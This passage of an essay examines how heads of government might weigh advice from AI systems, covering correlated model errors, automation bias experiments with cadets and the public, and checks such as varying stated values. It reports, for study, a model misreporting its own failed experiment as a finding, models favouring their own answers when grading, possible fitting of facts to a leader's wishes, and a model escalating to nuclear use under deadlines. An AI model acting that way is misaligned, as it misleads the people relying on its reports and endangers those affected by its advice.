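If each question has four options and wrong answers are scattered at random, the chance that two wrong advisers give the same answer, *s*, is one third. Agreement then raises the chance that an answer is correct from 50 to 75 per cent. If *s* is 60 per cent, agreement raises it only to about 62 per cent. A leader who needed to be 70 per cent sure, and who assumed that wrong answers were random, would go ahead in both cases, even though the chance in the second is too low.

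Errors can be even more alike than that. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At that rate, agreement in the example would raise the chance to only 53 per cent. A majority vote of 15 models got 84 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but if each question had four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right just as often (1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7 per cent).

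A leader does not know in advance which model is best, so a vote may still beat relying on one picked at random. Adding more models does not solve the problem either. When Wilson's comparison pooled all 274 bots instead of the top ten, the team fell 12 points behind the professionals. The legal questions and the forecasts had definite answers, so the figures may differ for advice on strategy.

Models also tend to favour their own work when they judge it against somebody else's. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes research by Jinming Yang and colleagues on 20 models, in which more advanced models were just as biased towards their own answers, and sometimes more biased. A president who asks an AI system to choose between its own plan and a general's repeats Eisenhower's mistake of asking Strauss about clean bombs.

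### Can a model separate facts from values?

Attlee could call Blackett a layman in politics. That reply does not work on an AI system, which has no single field and writes about diplomacy as fluently as about physics. The leader has to question the claims instead of the adviser's training.

An AI system can sort its claims by type on request. In the case for a blockade, it might label the effect on a rival's oil imports as a technical estimate, the rival's likely response as a political forecast, and the view that a 10 per cent risk of war is acceptable as a value judgement. The leader can use these labels to decide which expert should examine each claim. The labels do not prove that the system kept the claims separate when it worked out its answer, or that it listed all the relevant facts.

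Staff can test an AI adviser by changing the values it is given and checking whether its factual estimates change too. They tell the system in one conversation that the president would accept a 20 per cent risk of war, and in another that he would accept only 1 per cent. The recommendation should change, but the estimated risk should not. If the estimate drops along with the president's tolerance, the system has been adjusting its facts to fit a conclusion.

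Labels also fail when a model misinterprets its own evidence. In Epoch's tests, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models but limited their text so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. Hong and colleagues report that Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the other models could do. A reader would have taken Astra's mistake for a technical fact. Only someone who examined the set-up could have caught it, much as the Livermore and Los Alamos physicists had to examine the instruments behind Teller's laser.

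### How soldiers and civilians treat AI advice

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. In 2003 it contributed to two accidents with the Patriot air defence system that killed three people. The system's automated identification failed, and its crews' established practice was to leave it on its automatic settings.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes those accidents and reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the AI's advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Heads of government who have used a chatbot and read a few briefings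 may well belong to the middle group.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 Army cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy. The cadets did better than 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft from its wings and tail, then saw the advice and could change their answer.

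| | Matched public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice, without advice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer when it gave one (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow the AI system into an error. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, and it made almost no difference whether the adviser was a person or a machine. This is what the reassuring argument predicts. The matched public hardly distinguished between extensively tested advisers and those still in testing.

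Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference but accept that they cannot prove it. They surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common, and fewer than half the invited cadets took part. Neither knowledge of AI nor skill in the practice rounds predicted who would follow wrong advice, so something else about the cadets may have protected them.

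These figures also come from rounds in which participants could easily check the AI system's answers by comparing the aircraft with a guide. A president has no such guide for checking an estimate of how a rival government will respond to an attack.

A good track record can weaken the other checks. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more errors of this kind when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A leader who has seen an AI system give a thousand correct answers has little reason to look closely at the next one. If that answer is a drastic recommendation, the leader examines it less carefully, even though the past record is least informative about such recommendations.

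People may also apply different standards to machines. Participants in a study by Kamijo and colleagues were more forgiving of repeated advice from an algorithm than from a human expert, so an AI system could recommend the same drastic action week after week and lose less credibility than a scientist would.

If AI systems made more proposals than human advisers, equally careful checks would let more unsound advice through. An AI system can draft a hundred drastic proposals in an afternoon, while a scientist may hesitate for months before taking one to a president. Suppose a leader's checks have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each unsound drastic proposal. If human advisers bring five such proposals, the chance that at least one gets through is about 5 per cent. If officials with AI systems bring 100, it is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

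### Refusing a sound proposal because a machine made it

Leaders might instead make the opposite error and reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement. Trusting the system would have meant holding fire, so distrust of machines does not always make leaders more cautious.

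In the West Point experiment, cadets and the public alike failed to act on correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure is probably misleading as a measure of such distrust. For cadets, it appears to include trials in which the AI system agreed with them, so a cadet who had the right answer and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice. Each of the 236 cadets did five of the easier rounds, and an AI system advised them in about four-ninths of all rounds, which makes roughly 524 trials with AI advice, close to the 516 used for the cadets' figure. Kahn and colleagues also say that they cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

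Political incentives are a better reason to expect this error. Singer reports that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". A president who took a drastic step on a machine's advice and failed would struggle to defend the decision, but one who ignored the advice might never have to explain why. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blamed harmful action more than equally harmful inaction.

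When the possible harm and good are equal, the formula for adopting advice requires a 50 per cent chance that the proposal is sound. If the leader also expects to lose office should the machine be wrong, and minds that as much as the harm to the country, the loss doubles and the required chance rises to 2 / (2 + 1), or 67 per cent. The leader would then refuse a machine's proposal with a 60 per cent chance of being sound, but would have accepted it from a scientist who could share the blame.

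An official can get round this by checking the AI system's proposal and presenting it under their own name. That may save a good idea, but if the leader then asks the system for a second opinion, they will unknowingly be consulting the proposal's original source.

### Practical measures and what they cost

The simplest precaution is to avoid telling the AI system what the leader wants, or to tell it the opposite. Egorov and Sonin's test goes further by varying the user's hopes and beliefs separately. Models often change their answers even when the wording stays the same, so staff have to ask many times. If a system recommends a strike in 50 per cent of answers to one wording and 70 per cent to another, staff need about 90 answers to each wording to be reasonably sure the difference is not chance (at the usual 5 per cent significance level, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting it).

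With Egorov and Sonin's four wordings, that makes 360 answers. An AI system can produce each one without access to the earlier conversations, whereas nobody could have asked Cherwell the same question 360 times. Asking the AI system this way takes staff time and makes the advice less useful, because a system that has not been given the leader's aims cannot fit its recommendation to them. The leader also has to avoid telling the staff which answer he or she hopes for.

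Before acting, leaders can also require a written forecast that gives a probability, a date and an event that would prove it wrong. Cherwell's minute came close, and Tizard could attack it because it specified 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. Over time, written forecasts build a record for both human and AI advisers. But they can leak, and a document giving a planned operation a 30 per cent chance of failure would help the enemy and the leader's opponents at home. Advisers who know they will be scored may also avoid bold numbers, and nobody can score a forecast about a course the leader refused.

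To get an independent second source, a leader needs people who write down their own answers from the original evidence before they see the AI system's. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs against automation bias make users think critically and check the output independently. Asking the system for explanations is not enough, since explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. Independent checking is expensive because a government has to keep experts who could do the work without the AI system, and give them time and access to secret material.

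Using models from different developers, trained on different material where possible, can also help. But the most accurate models tend to make the same mistakes, so a less similar model may also be less accurate. Staff can learn more from looking at where the models' answers differ than from taking a vote. For example, if two models give different answers on whether the navy has enough ships, staff can count the ships.

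Time is the most valuable protection before an irreversible step, and the hardest to get. Singer writes that leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify a nuclear attack and decide how to respond, and that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons can cut this to less than ten. Nobody can run 360 conversations in that time, so a government has to examine its options and test its AI systems before a crisis. Presidents have had days or months to decide on most of the drastic proposals they considered, such as a new weapon, a public renunciation or a preventive war.

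Delay can reduce the gain from good advice. Suppose a proposal is 70 per cent likely to be sound, the possible gain and loss are equal, and a two-week review would catch half of the unsound proposals without rejecting any sound ones. The review cuts the chance of a loss from 30 to 15 per cent, which reduces the expected loss by 0.15 of the possible loss. The delay reduces the expected gain by 0.7 times the share of the gain that disappears in two weeks. The review is therefore worthwhile if the delay would destroy less than about a fifth of the gain (0.15 / 0.7 = 21 per cent).

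An adviser who says there is no time for a review is claiming that the delay would do more harm than skipping the review. Before agreeing to skip it, the leader should ask someone else to check the deadline, particularly if the urgent recommendation comes from an AI system. In Payne's crisis games, GPT-5.2 was far more likely to use nuclear weapons when it had a deadline.
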